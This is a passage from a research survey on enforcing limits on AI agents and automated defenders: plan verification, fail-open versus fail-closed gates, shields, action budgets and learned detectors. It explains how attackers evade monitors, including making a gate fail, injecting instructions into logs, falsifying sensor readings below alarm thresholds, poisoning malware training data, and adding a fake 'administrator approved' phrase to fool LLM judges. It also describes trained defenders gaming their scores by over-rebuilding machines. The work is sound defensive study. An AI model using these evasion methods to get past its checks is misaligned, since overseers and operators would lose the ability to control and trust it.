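An agent that is refused halfway through a task may already have done something it cannot undo. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the agent write a plan before it calls any tool. The plan is a small program made of steps, tool calls and conditions. An automated verifier tries to prove that every call will have valid arguments, that the plan can never get stuck, and that every path through it obeys the policy.

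In one example, a customer wants to cancel a reservation. The model's plan looks up the booking, cancels it if it is less than 24 hours old, and otherwise declines. The policy also requires a check that the customer has not flown any part of the trip. The verifier reports that this check is missing, and the model repairs the plan before any change is made to the reservation. Plans can include ready-made parts for standard procedures such as refunds. With these parts, 65 of 68 plans passed within eight attempts, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

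While the agent works, a gate still checks every call, because the agent may depart from the plan and some plans never fully pass verification. After a refusal, the agent checks the remaining steps and looks for another permitted route. Plans also help with liveness rules, which a gate cannot enforce by refusing actions. If a policy says that the agent must read back every file it writes, the verifier can reject any plan that lets the agent finish without doing so. The agent might still stop early, but it has a correct plan to follow.

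On 207 tasks with four models, no run broke a formalised rule. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88.0% of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56.0% under the best other defence. On the retail tasks it completed 90.4%, compared with 46.5% with no defence and at most 38.6% under the other defences. The planning raised the cost of an airline task from $0.32 to $0.80.

The contribution of the verification itself is less clear. He et al. added the parts of the system one at a time on the airline tasks. With Gemini 3 Flash, the success rate was 32% with an unverified plan and did not change when verification was added. The ready-made parts raised it to 38%, and the gate raised it to 62%. The agent finished 62% of the tasks both with and without the gate, but without it, many of those runs broke a rule along the way and did not count as successes. The researchers did not test the gate without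 a plan in this comparison.

With no defence, Opus finished 30.2% of a set of long computer tasks, but only 11.6% without breaking a rule. With Soteria it finished fewer tasks overall, 18.6%, but broke no rules in those. All these results depend on the tools' descriptions. If a tool does something that its description omits, the proof about the plan may be wrong.

### When the gate itself fails

When a gate crashes, loses its connection or takes too long to answer, a fail-closed system refuses the action and a fail-open system lets it proceed. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling agents, fails closed in all three cases. Reddy and colleagues made their airline checks fail open so that a bug in a check would not block legitimate work. Failing open is reasonable when the only danger is an agent's own mistakes, but it is risky against an attacker, who could get past the gate by making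 it fail.

The defect that Shaw found in the coding agent's hook shows how this can happen. For certain unusual arguments, the hook failed before it asked for a decision. A fail-closed session refused the call, but a fail-open session did not stop it and only added one to a counter of missing records. Fail-open was the default, even for agents whose policy was otherwise enforced, so if an administrator switched on enforcement and changed nothing else, the hook would not have stopped calls when it failed.

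*No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026), a companion study, tested the fail-closed setting by crashing parts of the same system while agents were using it. In 17,810 calls, no agent with that setting ran a call without a recorded permission. The decision service saves each decision before it answers, and does not answer if it cannot save. Saving took about 45% of the service's time per decision. On a laptop, the service could make about 58 decisions a second for one customer organisation with acceptable delay.

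Overload has the same effect as a crash. Each worker process in the service accepts 64 requests at a time and rejects the rest, so in a busy period fail-closed agents stop working and fail-open agents run unchecked. A fail-closed client also refuses permitted calls when the decision arrives too late, and in a larger set of fault tests, 3.6% of decisions arrived after the client's two-second deadline.

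Denying by default can also block harmless calls when the gate is working but cannot determine what a call would do. *LEANGUARD* (2026) refuses general shell commands, market orders without a price, and tools whose behaviour nobody has reviewed. In one group of tests, it issued 3,187 denials for such reasons. Some of those calls may have been harmless, but allowing them would have meant trusting the agent about their effects.

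When a machine acts in the physical world, blocking all its actions can be dangerous. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* describes a fail-closed system and acknowledges that failing closed may itself cause failures in time-critical work. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a gate for robots, refuses ordinary actions whenever a check fails, but it can authorise a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping, releasing a dangerous grip or returning to a marked safe position. These actions have their own policy with strict conditions, and the robot must never carry out the model's original command just because the gate has crashed.

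The malware detector needs a similar exception. If its gate fails and refuses every quarantine, the malware keeps running until someone repairs the gate. A designer could authorise the detector in advance to quarantine newly downloaded files during such a failure, since an administrator can easily restore them, while still blocking any action that affects the operating system.

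## How are automated network defenders kept within limits?

An automated network defender can disconnect machines, rebuild them from a clean copy, lock user accounts and block traffic between parts of a network. Most of these actions are harder to undo than quarantining a downloaded file. Each stops an attacker by taking something away from legitimate users, so a mistaken response can do as much damage as an attack.

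### How a defender does damage

Researchers often train network defenders by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulated network and adjusts its behaviour to raise a numerical score. Training can therefore produce a defender that sacrifices whatever the score undervalues. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) describes the score in CAGE Challenge 2, a widely used simulation. At each step, the defender loses 10 points if the attacker disrupts a machine and 1 point if the defender rebuilds one, which interrupts its service. On these two terms alone, the defender could rebuild nine healthy machines for each rebuild that prevented a disruption and score no worse than if it had rebuilt none. It can also make the opposite mistake and leave a compromised machine running to avoid an interruption,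 while the attacker copies its data.

Attackers may try to provoke an automated defender into unnecessary responses. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) lists this among an attacker's main goals. For example, a criminal who cannot break into a shop's payment server might still be able to send it requests that appear in its logs. If the requests look like traces of an infection, the defender may disconnect the server, causing the outage the criminal wanted.

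### Looking ahead with a shield

A gate that blocks only actions that would directly break a rule can act too late in network defense, because the attacker can also break the rule. Suppose a database and its backup must never both be compromised. If one is already compromised, the gate lets the defender wait, since waiting doesn't break the rule, but the attacker can then compromise the other. A shield is a gate that permits an action only if the defender can still prevent the rule from being broken afterwards, whatever the attacker does.

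A network of two identical web servers is small enough to work through by hand. Attacker and defender take turns. The attacker can infect one clean server that is online, or do nothing. The defender can wait, isolate a server, or rebuild an isolated server and put it back online. The rule is that the servers must never both be infected and never both be isolated. Designers compute the shield in four steps:

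1. They turn the rule into an automaton, as Schneider did. Here it needs only two states, "rule kept" and "rule broken", with no way back from the second.
2. They combine the automaton with a model of what each side can do. Each position in the resulting game records the condition of both servers and whose turn it is. Since the servers are interchangeable and play ends when the rule is broken, there are 12 positions.
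3. They mark the four positions that already break the rule and work backwards. If it is the attacker's turn, they mark a position when any one move leads to a marked position. If it is the defender's turn, they mark it only when every move does. The first pass marks one more position, in which one server is infected, the other is clean and the attacker moves next. The second pass marks nothing, so the calculation ends with seven positions from which the defender can always keep the rule.
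4. They permit only the actions that lead to an unmarked position.

The result is a table that the gate can look up on each of the defender's turns:

| Condition of the servers | Permitted | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Both clean | Wait; isolate one | Nothing |
| One infected, one clean | Isolate either one | Wait |
| One isolated, one clean | Wait; rebuild the isolated one | Isolate the clean one |
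| One isolated, one infected | Wait | Isolate the infected one; rebuild the isolated one |

The second row shows that a shield can forbid the defender from doing nothing. It also permits the defender to isolate the clean server and leave the infected one running, which is a poor defence but satisfies the rule. The defender must then wait forever. Even if the defender isolates the infected server instead, the attacker can infect the other one before the rebuild, and the defender must again wait forever.

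A better rule would require at least one clean server to be online at all times. For this rule, the calculation marks every position, including the one where both servers are clean, so no defender could guarantee it, however well trained. More servers would only delay the failure, because the defender needs two moves to repair what the attacker infects in one. If the defender could rebuild an infected server in one move, the guarantee would be possible.

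### Five machines and a forgotten link

*Shielded Analysis* (Hsain and Almuhammadi, 2026) applies this method to a simulated network with a gateway, a web server, a workstation, a database and a backup server. A forgotten remote-access link leads directly from the gateway to the workstation. The rule requires that the database and the backup never both be compromised or destroyed, and that at least three machines stay in service. A second automaton limits the attacker to two destructive actions.

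In a sample game, the attacker starts on the gateway, takes a forgotten link to the workstation and then infects the database. The defender isolates the database, and the attacker destroys the workstation. Three machines are still in service, including the infected gateway. Isolating the gateway would leave only two and break the rule that at least three must stay in service. Waiting would let the attacker destroy the gateway, which would also leave two. The defender first has to bring the workstation or the database back into service.

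The full game has 150,000 positions, many of which can never occur in play. The rule is already broken in 100,000 of them, and working backwards from these shows that another 26,270 are also losing for the defender. The starting position is among the remaining 23,730, so a successful defence exists. A successful defence also exists in four variants of the network and its rules.

The researchers then trained a defender and an attacker against each other, with the shield in force throughout. They trained ten pairs for each variant, over 3,000 games per pair, and measured the average share of clean machines in the last 200 games:

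| Variant | Clean machines | Share of defender's actions permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 53.9% | 71.8% |
| Many more links between machines | 22.7% | 70.7% |
| No limit on destructive actions | 47.5% | 46.3% |
| Only two machines must stay in service | 77.9% | 81.8% |
| Forgotten link removed | 80.7% | 73.3% |

The defender kept the rule in every game, even in the variant where fewer than a quarter of the machines were clean. A proof that a defence exists is therefore a poor guide to how well the network will work during an attack. Removing one unnecessary link helped slightly more than relaxing the rule, without reducing the company's protection. The study did not include a defender without a shield, so it does not measure how much the shield improved on ordinary training.

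The method also becomes impractical for larger networks. Each machine can be in one of five conditions, so 20 machines have about 95 trillion combinations, even before the designer adds turns or automata. Könighofer and colleagues describe shields that analyse only the next few steps while the system runs. These need much less storage but cannot guarantee an answer in time, so they suit systems that can safely pause, which a defender under attack usually cannot do.

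### Handing over to a simpler controller

The Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed for control systems in the 1990s, avoids having to analyse every possible defence. It pairs a complex controller with a simple, verified one. A switch gives control to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the system safe.

For the two web servers, the simple controller could follow three instructions: isolate an infected server if the other is online, rebuild an isolated server if the other is clean, and otherwise wait. Engineers would only have to prove that following these instructions never breaks the rule. If the trained defender proposed to wait while one server was infected, the switch would have to act at once, because the attacker could break the rule on the next turn.

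A shield would stop the trained defender from waiting but let it choose which server to isolate. The Simplex switch takes that choice away, which in this case guarantees the sensible response. However, Simplex must take over whenever the simple controller might soon be unable to cope, even if the trained defender could have handled the situation. It may therefore make less use of the trained defender's skill than a shield would, though it needs less computation.

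Finding a suitable simple controller is harder for a network than for many machines. A factory robot can often stop safely, but disconnecting every computer causes the outage the company wants to avoid. Simple instructions can also perform badly, as they did in a test on CAGE Challenge 4.

### Budgets on CAGE Challenge 4

CAGE Challenge 4 simulates a company network with nine subnets. Five defending agents, each with a partial view of the network, work together for 500 steps against an automated attacker. In *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response*, Silva (2026) gave the defenders three budgets for each run: 50 rebuilds, 20 firewall changes, and 10 rebuilds of machines with no visible sign of infection. The number of rebuilds is a proxy for downtime. Silva chose these budgets as a stress test, and a real company would set its own.

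All the defenders trained without budgets exceeded the downtime budget in every run. They averaged 311 to 430 rebuilds, roughly six to nine times the limit. Silva then trained defenders with a penalty for each type of cost, which increased whenever the average cost was over budget. A separate check was meant to block costly actions once a budget had run out. The table shows the main results, where a score closer to zero is better:

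| Defender | Average score | Average rebuilds | Runs over the downtime budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | −6,792 | 0 | 0% |
| Acts at random | −5,149 | 426.1 | 100% |
| Follows simple fixed rules | −8,124 | 115.9 | 100% |
| Trained without budgets | −3,979 | 355.4 | 100% |
| Same design, trained with budgets | −6,992 | 15.5 | 0.3% |
| More elaborate design with budgets | −8,144 | 48.2 | 13.8% |

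The simpler design with budgets exceeded its budget in only 2 of 600 runs and in none of the 120 runs on unfamiliar network layouts. However, it scored slightly worse than a defender that did nothing, which also stayed within budget. Silva argues that staying within budget justifies a lower score. These results show that training can prevent excessive rebuilding, but not that the remaining actions protect the network.

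In the challenge's own evaluation, the best hand-written defender scored −113 and the best trained one −193, both much better than the defenders in Silva's study. Silva uses these scores only as a guide to scale, because the published results do not record the costs of each action. The scores still suggest that the study's defenders were weak, so stronger ones might not overspend by the same factor. The hand-written defender's success also shows that fixed rules can work well when experts design them carefully, whereas the simple rules in Silva's test rebuilt a machine after every alert about a malicious process.

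A cap on rebuilds is like Ray's daily spending cap, so a gate should be able to enforce it exactly. In Silva's published procedure, however, the remaining budget is updated only after all five agents have acted. With one rebuild left, all five can order one, which may explain some of the overruns. It cannot explain why the defender averaged 105 firewall changes against a budget of 20 in a further trial of 100 runs, where the check evidently did not work as a hard limit.

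Penalties during training only make harmful actions less likely. The same is true of the method that Mujtaba and colleagues propose, which adjusts a trained defender without retraining it. They mix the defender's probabilities for each action with those of a second policy that favours the operator's priorities:

π(*a*) = (1 − α) · π_trained(*a*) + α · π_priorities(*a*)

If the trained defender has a 40% probability of isolating a healthy server and the second policy would never do so, mixing them with α = 0.5 lowers the probability to 20%, whereas a shield that forbade the action would lower it to zero. Mixing is still useful for priorities that are hard to state as strict rules, such as how much secrecy matters relative to uninterrupted service. Operators can change α during an attack. The researchers report that the method worked on simulated networks of 16 to 61 machines.

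### A short list of actions for language models

Security teams also use language models to read alerts and propose responses. A model that could write its own commands would have practically unlimited options. Koutidis and colleagues restrict the model to six types of action: block an internet address, end a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user account, or run a script from a prepared template. The model chooses a type and supplies a detail, such as the address to block.

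Ordinary code then checks that the type is on the list and that the detail has the right format. It inserts the detail into a prepared command and checks the result for forbidden programs and characters. The system also limits the number of actions in each cycle and waits before repeating an action on the same target.

The researchers tested this design with 54 alerts from three simulated attacks, and the model proposed 41 actions:

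- For a password-guessing attack, it correctly proposed blocking the attacker's address 36 times.
- For an attack that opened a remote command line, it proposed ending a process but gave the wrong target. The researchers report that the format check would have rejected this command.
- For the misuse of a valid account, it proposed blocking an address four times, when the appropriate response was to disable the account.

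Every action required a person's approval, and the system carried out none of them. The test therefore shows which actions the model proposed, but not how they would have affected working machines.

The list of permitted actions prevents the model from inventing a destructive command, but a permitted action can still hit the wrong target. For example, the address of the company's own mail server has the right format, so the format check would let the model block it. Designers could add a list of addresses that the defender may never block. They would also have to decide whether the defender should be allowed to delete files automatically.

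Koutidis and colleagues also placed a filter in front of the model. The filter uses a language model to look for injected instructions in the logs. On 200 attack texts, it reduced the miss rate from 75% to 5.5%, and it wrongly blocked one of 1,000 harmless log entries. The median time per request rose from 0.3 to 14 seconds. The researchers took the attack texts from general collections of harmful requests, embedded them in log entries and disguised some of them. None were written to get a particular machine disconnected, so the result is little evidence of how well the filter prevents outages that attackers provoke.

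### Which actions need approval?

Some designs require a person's approval only for actions that are hard to reverse. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) describes three tiers of action. The system may search logs and gather other information freely. It may take reversible actions, such as quarantining a mailbox, after a second language model has checked the evidence. Disconnecting a machine or shutting down part of the network requires a person's approval. The design also calls for a script to undo each proposed action, a trial on a copy of the network, and a switch that returns the system to basic logging in under a minute.

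*SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) adapts an idea from the regulation of self-driving cars, which may drive themselves only under approved conditions. For a network defender, the conditions cover the machine, the time, the sensitivity of the data and the type of response. In one example, the defender may isolate an ordinary test computer without approval but needs two approvals to isolate a system that serves customers. During maintenance, it may only make recommendations. Clear signs of ransomware can temporarily widen its authority.

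Kang and colleagues count the quarantine of a single machine as reversible if the operator can undo it within minutes, while Vallabhaneni and colleagues put disconnecting a machine in the tier for irreversible actions. Both views are reasonable, because reconnecting a shop's payment server takes minutes but does not recover the sales lost while it was offline. A sensible classification therefore has to depend on the machine's role as well as the technical action.

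Kang and colleagues use two false alarms to show why timing matters. In one, a defender mistakes an approved transfer of many files for ransomware and isolates a critical server. The defender had no information about the planned transfer, so the paper proposes letting it only make recommendations when such information is missing. In the other, a clock error after maintenance causes many one-time passwords to fail, and the defender locks accounts across the whole organisation. A safer response would slow down login attempts or ask users for more proof of identity. Kang and colleagues would also remove organisation-wide lockouts from the defender's default powers.

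Neither design has been tested as a way to limit harm. Kang and colleagues only analyse invented scenarios, while Vallabhaneni and colleagues tested detection and speed. On eight days of real network records, their system found 87% of the attack events, and 91% of its alarms were correct. It produced a recommendation in a median of 6.3 seconds, not counting the time a person takes to decide. The trained part of the system chose only between kinds of investigation and a final verdict, so the tests don't show whether the approval tiers or the undo scripts work.

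### When the model of the network is wrong

A shield's guarantee holds only if the real network behaves like the model. A designer who did not know about Hsain and Almuhammadi's forgotten link, for example, would leave it out of the model. Comparing their calculations with and without the link shows that the resulting shield would treat 128 extra positions as safe, even though an attacker who knew about the link could break the rule from any of them. Some of these positions may never occur in play, but the shield would give no warning if one did.

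The attacker may also be faster than the model assumes. In the example with two web servers, the shield relies on the defender getting a turn after each infection. If both servers have the same administrator password, an attacker might infect both at once. The rule would then be broken even though the shield had permitted only actions that were safe in the model.

In Hsain and Almuhammadi's model, the shield looks up which actions are safe in a table that distinguishes clean machines from those with infections the defender has not noticed. A real defender cannot tell these machines apart, so it cannot know which entry applies. The model also assumes that every action succeeds, but a real attempt to isolate a machine may fail or take effect late.

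Könighofer and colleagues describe probabilistic shields for actions with uncertain outcomes, which block an action if the estimated probability of staying safe is too low. These shields need realistic probabilities, but an attacker can change behaviour after the designer has estimated them.

Simulated tests of trained defenders have similar limits. Silva counted rebuild commands rather than minutes of lost service, and the simulation included no staff who might notice a mistake. When Silva tested defenders against an attacker that kept learning, the simpler design's score fell by at most 476 points with budgets and 1,147 without them. That result is encouraging, but it comes from one trained defender of each type in the same simulation. It cannot show how often either would disconnect a healthy machine on a live network, where alerts are noisier and people keep changing the equipment.

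Designers can at least make the system check whether its model still matches its surroundings. Könighofer and colleagues describe a method by Fulton and Platzer that restricts a learner to a verified strategy while its surroundings behave as the proof assumed. When they no longer do, the learner may also choose actions that the proof does not cover. Reducing a network defender's authority at that point would be safer. If a machine that the model treats as unreachable becomes infected, the defender could keep gathering information and recommending responses, but leave disconnecting machines to a person until someone has corrected the model.

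## What can be enforced when no exact rule exists?

Spending caps and approval lists work because someone can write the rule down exactly. No exact test exists for many other dangers, such as an image altered to fool a classifier, a water plant running abnormally, or an email containing personal data. Designers can instead estimate a rule from examples. A gate can apply an estimated rule as mechanically as a spending cap, but the rule will sometimes be wrong, and attackers can search for inputs it gets wrong.

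### Invariants learned from a neural network

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer contains many simple units, called neurons, which compute numbers from the output of the layer before. An altered image may look almost the same as the original and still cause unusual activity inside the network. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *NIC*, used this activity to detect altered inputs. Their method, neural network invariant checking, learns two kinds of pattern from ordinary inputs. A value invariant describes the numbers that one layer normally produces. A provenance invariant describes how activity in one layer normally leads to activity in the next. (Provenance here means a path through the network, not the history behind an agent's action.)

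Learning the provenance invariant directly would be impractical, because a single layer can have hundreds of thousands of neurons. NIC therefore attaches to each layer a small classifier that predicts the network's final answer from that layer alone. The provenance invariant describes which pairs of predictions normally occur in neighbouring layers. For example, a prediction of "bat" may change to "bird" at the next layer, because both animals have wings, but "dog" rarely changes to "bird".

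These are invariants only in a loose sense. Each is a probability distribution, and NIC measures how well a new input fits it. A final classifier, also trained only on ordinary inputs, combines the measurements into one verdict.

In one test of NIC, an attacker had retrained a face recognition network to identify anyone as A.J. Buckley if the photo contained a certain patch. On a patched photo of Mark Pellegrino, one layer's classifier gave Pellegrino a probability of 87%, and the next layer's gave Buckley 93%. The two layers agree closely on normal photos, so NIC flagged this one.

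Across 11 kinds of attack, NIC detected about 90% or more of the altered images in nearly all tests. It wrongly flagged about 4% or fewer of the ordinary images in collections of small pictures, but between 7% and 16% in ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) tested NIC independently, with attackers who knew nothing about the detector, and also found it strong against most attacks.

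### Attackers who know the detector

An informed attacker looks for an input that fools both the classifier and the detector. Ma and colleagues tried this against NIC. The attack always failed when they kept one of its settings within a range used in earlier research. Without that limit, it succeeded 97% of the time on two datasets of small images.

To succeed, the attack had to change the images more, often until people could no longer recognise them. Finding a successful image took about 420 seconds against a single NIC detector and 1,200 seconds against three, compared with one second without a detector. These obstacles would deter a malware author less, because a program does not have to look normal to people and 20 minutes is a short time to spend on a file that can attack many companies.

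The other published tests with informed attackers cover detectors similar to NIC, not NIC itself. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) had already designed attacks against ten detectors. Five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images.

Such attacks are difficult partly because a change that fools the classifier may make the input easier for the detector to spot. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Carlini, 2021) adjusted each change so that progress against one did not undo progress against the other. This reduced the accuracy of four defended classifiers to 0%, and their detectors caught nothing. The detector in *ADC* (2021) checked whether the objects in a picture belonged together. It missed 20% of ordinary attacks and 91% of informed ones.

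Results from 2026 follow the same pattern. *VectorSmuggle* (2026) examines data hidden in embedding stores, which are databases that hold texts or other items as lists of numbers. An informed attacker found altered entries that an anomaly detector rated as more normal than the clean data. The paper recommends using cryptography to check where entries came from instead of relying on statistics. *NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida and Khan, 2026) extends the idea behind NIC by recording activity across a whole network as a graph, and it covers two malware classifiers. Its detector scored above 96% on the main measures for images, but the attacks were designed to fool the classifiers, not the detector.

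*Attacking the Trusted Imagination* (2026) reports an exception, involving an attack that corrupts the future video frames a model imagines before it acts. The detector measures how far the frames depart from what the model normally produces. When the attacker tried to avoid detection, the measured corruption fell from 0.279 to 0.064. The attack does harm by making the frames abnormal, so hiding the abnormality removes most of the harm. The same is not true of malware, because a file can look ordinary and still be dangerous.

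The choice of comparison can also make a learned rule look better than it is. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) tested a rule about the order of events in an agent's session. The rule flagged 1,879 of 1,919 sessions in which an attack succeeded, and only 40 of 601 in which no data got out. But attackers had poisoned the agent's memory in those 601 sessions too. The rule could not separate attacks from ordinary traffic, which a deployed detector has to do.

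### Learned models of industrial plants

Sensor readings in an industrial plant constrain one another. If a pump is filling a tank, the water level should rise. A common way to learn these relationships is to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses all the readings into a few numbers and then reconstructs them. It reconstructs unusual combinations less accurately than normal ones, so the detector raises an alarm when the error exceeds a threshold.

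*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2020) studies attackers who disturb a plant and change the sensor readings to hide the disturbance. A simple method is to replay readings recorded on a normal day, but this worked badly unless the attacker controlled at least 95% of the readings. With fewer, replay increased the number of alarms because the recorded readings did not fit the current ones.

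The researchers' own attacks adjusted a few readings to fit the rest. In data from a water distribution system, changing 4 of 82 sensors reduced the detector's recall, the share of the attack it recognised, from 68% to 12%. One attacker, who had no access to the detector, trained a separate autoencoder on intercepted data and used it to turn abnormal readings into plausible ones within milliseconds. The method worked against three types of detector, and the researchers also demonstrated their attacks on a real industrial testbed.

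### Staying under the threshold

An attacker can also cause damage in steps too small to trigger an alarm. Suppose a controller keeps the water level in a tank at 200 cm. Every minute, a detector predicts the sensor's reading from the previous reading and the amount of water pumped since, and raises an alarm if the actual reading differs by more than 1 cm.

An attacker who controls the sensor subtracts 0.5 cm from the first reading, 1.0 cm from the second, and so on. The controller responds to each apparent shortfall by pumping in another 0.5 cm. If nothing else affects the level and the sensor has no noise, the attack proceeds as follows, with all levels in centimetres:

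| Minute | True level | Amount subtracted | Reading | Predicted reading | Difference | True level after pumping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200.0 | 0.5 | 199.5 | 200.0 | 0.5 | 200.5 |
| 2 | 200.5 | 1.0 | 199.5 | 200.0 | 0.5 | 201.0 |
| 3 | 201.0 | 1.5 | 199.5 | 200.0 | 0.5 | 201.5 |
| 60 | 229.5 | 30.0 | 199.5 | 200.0 | 0.5 | 230.0 |

After an hour the water level in the tank is 30 cm too high, but the difference between the predicted and reported levels has never exceeded half the threshold. The detector fails because it bases each prediction on readings that the attacker has already falsified.

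*A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (Hashemi, Murguia and Ruths, 2017) analyses sensor attacks that avoid raising an alarm in a widely used detector. For a single sensor, the detector raises an alarm if *r*²/σ² exceeds a threshold α, where *r* is the difference between the actual and predicted readings and σ² is the normal variance of that difference. An attacker with full knowledge of the system can cancel the natural noise and choose any difference up to σ√α without causing an alarm.

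An absence of alarms could make an operator suspicious, because random noise normally causes a few. Hashemi and colleagues therefore describe a second attack that produces alarms at the usual rate. If 5% of readings normally trigger a false alarm, the attacker can exceed the threshold on 5% of readings. The attacker can falsify those readings by any amount, because the detector records only that they were over the threshold.

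### Reducing the damage possible without an alarm

A cumulative test can catch small errors that all point the same way. In the tank example, the detector could keep a running total of how far the readings fall below the predictions. Each minute it adds the shortfall and subtracts an allowance of 0.1 cm for normal variation, never letting the total drop below zero, and it raises an alarm when the total exceeds 2 cm. The attack increases the total by 0.4 cm every minute, so the alarm sounds in the sixth minute, when the water has risen by only 2.5 cm.

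An attacker who knows the allowance can slow down, falsifying the reading by an extra 0.1 cm each minute. The total then stays at zero, and the tank still gains 30 cm, but in five hours instead of one. The extra time gives an inspector a better chance to notice. A smaller allowance would slow the attack further but cause more false alarms.

More independent sensors also help. Erba and colleagues found that concealment worked less well when the attacker controlled fewer readings. Adding another level sensor to the same compromised controller helps little, because the attacker can falsify both readings. A flow meter with its own connection is more useful. Authenticated signals would let the detector verify that a reading arrived from the sensor unchanged, but many plants use decades-old equipment that does not support authentication.

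Designers can also accept that some attacks will go unnoticed and limit what those attacks can do. Hashemi and colleagues calculate the reachable set, which contains every state an attacker could push the plant into while keeping every difference within the threshold. Engineers can then adjust the controller to make this set smaller.

How large the error can grow depends heavily on the physical process. In the tank, nothing removes the extra water, so the error keeps growing. In a heated room, some of the extra heat escapes, so the error levels off. If 90% of the error remains after each minute and the attacker adds 0.5 degrees every minute, the error approaches 5 degrees, because 0.9 × 5 + 0.5 = 5. The tank needs a separate physical limit, such as a float valve that closes the inlet at 210 cm whatever the sensor reports. The valve enforces an exact rule even if the attacker completely fools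 the learned detector.

### Detecting unfamiliar malware

Drift detectors apply learned models of normality to malware detection. Malware classifiers lose accuracy as software changes, so a drift detector finds files that differ from the classifier's training data and sends the most unusual ones to human analysts. Malware then evades detection only if the classifier labels it harmless and the drift detector does not select it for inspection.

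In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) attacked both together. In their Windows experiment, analysts could inspect 500 of about 6,200 new files. The attacker had 10% of the training data and used it to build substitute models to develop the attack on. The attacker could change only 17 of the 2,381 features without breaking a program, and could only increase their values.

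More malware evaded the classifier when the attacker could make larger changes. About 78% evaded it when the attacker could raise each of the 17 features by up to a quarter of its range, and all of it did when the attacker could use the full range.

A drift detector called CADE uses an autoencoder to map files so that harmless and malicious ones form separate groups. It selects the files farthest from the centre of either group. When CADE was used, changes to the malware beyond a certain size reduced the attack's overall success, because they made the malware unlike anything in the training data.

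Another detector, Transcendent, selects files near the boundary between harmless and malicious. It can therefore miss an unusual file far from the boundary that CADE would select. For this reason, attacks designed only to fool the classifier worked better against Transcendent.

The researchers also tried poisoning, in which the attacker adds harmless files with a hidden pattern to the training data so that the retrained models accept malware with the same pattern. At the smallest size of change, 1,000 poisoned files raised the share of malware that passed the classifier from about 78% to 86%. When the malware also had to get past a drift detector, adding more poisoned files sometimes lowered the attack's overall success. The autoencoder had to keep the poisoned files distinguishable from one another, which moved them away from the harmless group.

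These effects help defenders somewhat, because an attacker who makes the largest possible change may attract attention. But with suitable settings, Yang and colleagues' attacks still succeeded at high rates. A drift detector provides no guarantee comparable to the proof that adding material to a file cannot lower a monotonic classifier's score.

### What a judge can achieve

A judge that checks emails for personal data usually produces a score, and the gate blocks an email if its score reaches a threshold. As with a malware detector, the choice of threshold trades misses against false blocks. Ray applies a classic statistical result to show that the information available to a judge sets a minimum false-block rate for each miss rate. Combining several judges that use the same information cannot lower this minimum, but adding information can, such as whether an instruction came from the user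 or from a web page.

A judge must also be able to use that information. Ray tested three models as judges on 123 pairs of cases, identical except that the instruction came from the user in one and from a tool's output in the other. The model with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) rated the unauthorised case as more suspicious in about 97% of pairs. The model with three billion did so in 56%, and the one with half a billion was no better than guessing.

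Small miss rates add up when an attacker can try repeatedly. If a judge misses each violation with probability β, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *H* attempts gets through is 1 − (1 − β)^*H*. With a miss rate of 5% and 20 attempts, this is 64%.

### What conformal calibration guarantees

Conformal calibration sets a threshold that guarantees a limit on the miss rate. Suppose a designer has 19 known violations and sets the threshold at the lowest score the judge gave any of them. A new violation gets through only if it scores lower than all 19. If it comes from the same source as the others, each of the 20 violations is equally likely to have the lowest score, so the chance of a miss is at most 1 in 20, or 5%. With 99 known violations, the designer could choose a threshold that misses four of them and still guarantee a miss rate of at most 5%, because (4 + 1)/(99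 + 1) = 0.05.

This guarantee needs no assumption about how the judge works or how its scores are distributed. It holds on average over possible sets of examples and future cases, so a particular threshold may do worse. It also limits only misses, so a bad judge can meet it by blocking nearly everything.

With fewer than 19 examples, no threshold based on their scores can guarantee a 5% miss rate, so the method has to block every action, which makes the guarantee true but useless. Longer runs need more examples. If the designer divides a 5% limit on total risk equally among 20 steps, each step may have a miss rate of only 0.25%, which requires at least 399 known violations. Ray notes that calibrating on whole runs avoids this division, but the designer then needs a collection of complete runs.

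Ray tested 23 judges on 97 ordinary instructions and 35 malicious ones from AgentDojo. Ray used half of the examples to set the threshold, so at most 18 violations were available for that step. With so few, the method blocked everything for every judge at a target of 5%.

At a target of 10%, one of the better judges, Gemma-2-9B, missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of compliant instructions. The same judge had an 81% chance of scoring a random violation above a random compliant instruction. A designer needs to know the false-block rate at the required miss rate, which that average does not show. The judges received only short instructions without the surrounding context, so they might do better in a real system.

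### When the attacker rewrites the evidence

The calibration guarantee depends on future violations resembling past ones. An attacker can break this resemblance by changing the text that the judge reads about a harmful action, without changing the action itself.

Ray tested this by adding a 16-token phrase stating that an administrator had already approved the request, without changing the request itself. Eight of the 11 judges then missed significantly more violations, with miss rates rising by 20 to 60 percentage points. For the other three, the change could have been due to chance. Ray used one prepared phrase and one fixed threshold, so an attacker who tried many phrases might do more damage.

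A designer can allow for such attacks by calibrating to a stricter target. If attackers can raise the miss rate by at most 2 percentage points, calibrating a single decision to 3% keeps the total within 5%. But this requires a proven upper limit on how much any attacker can raise the miss rate with, say, 16 added tokens. Tests can show only that the limit is at least as high as the largest increase found so far. For a target of 5%, the increases that Ray measured were already four to twelve times too large.

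### When blocking changes behaviour

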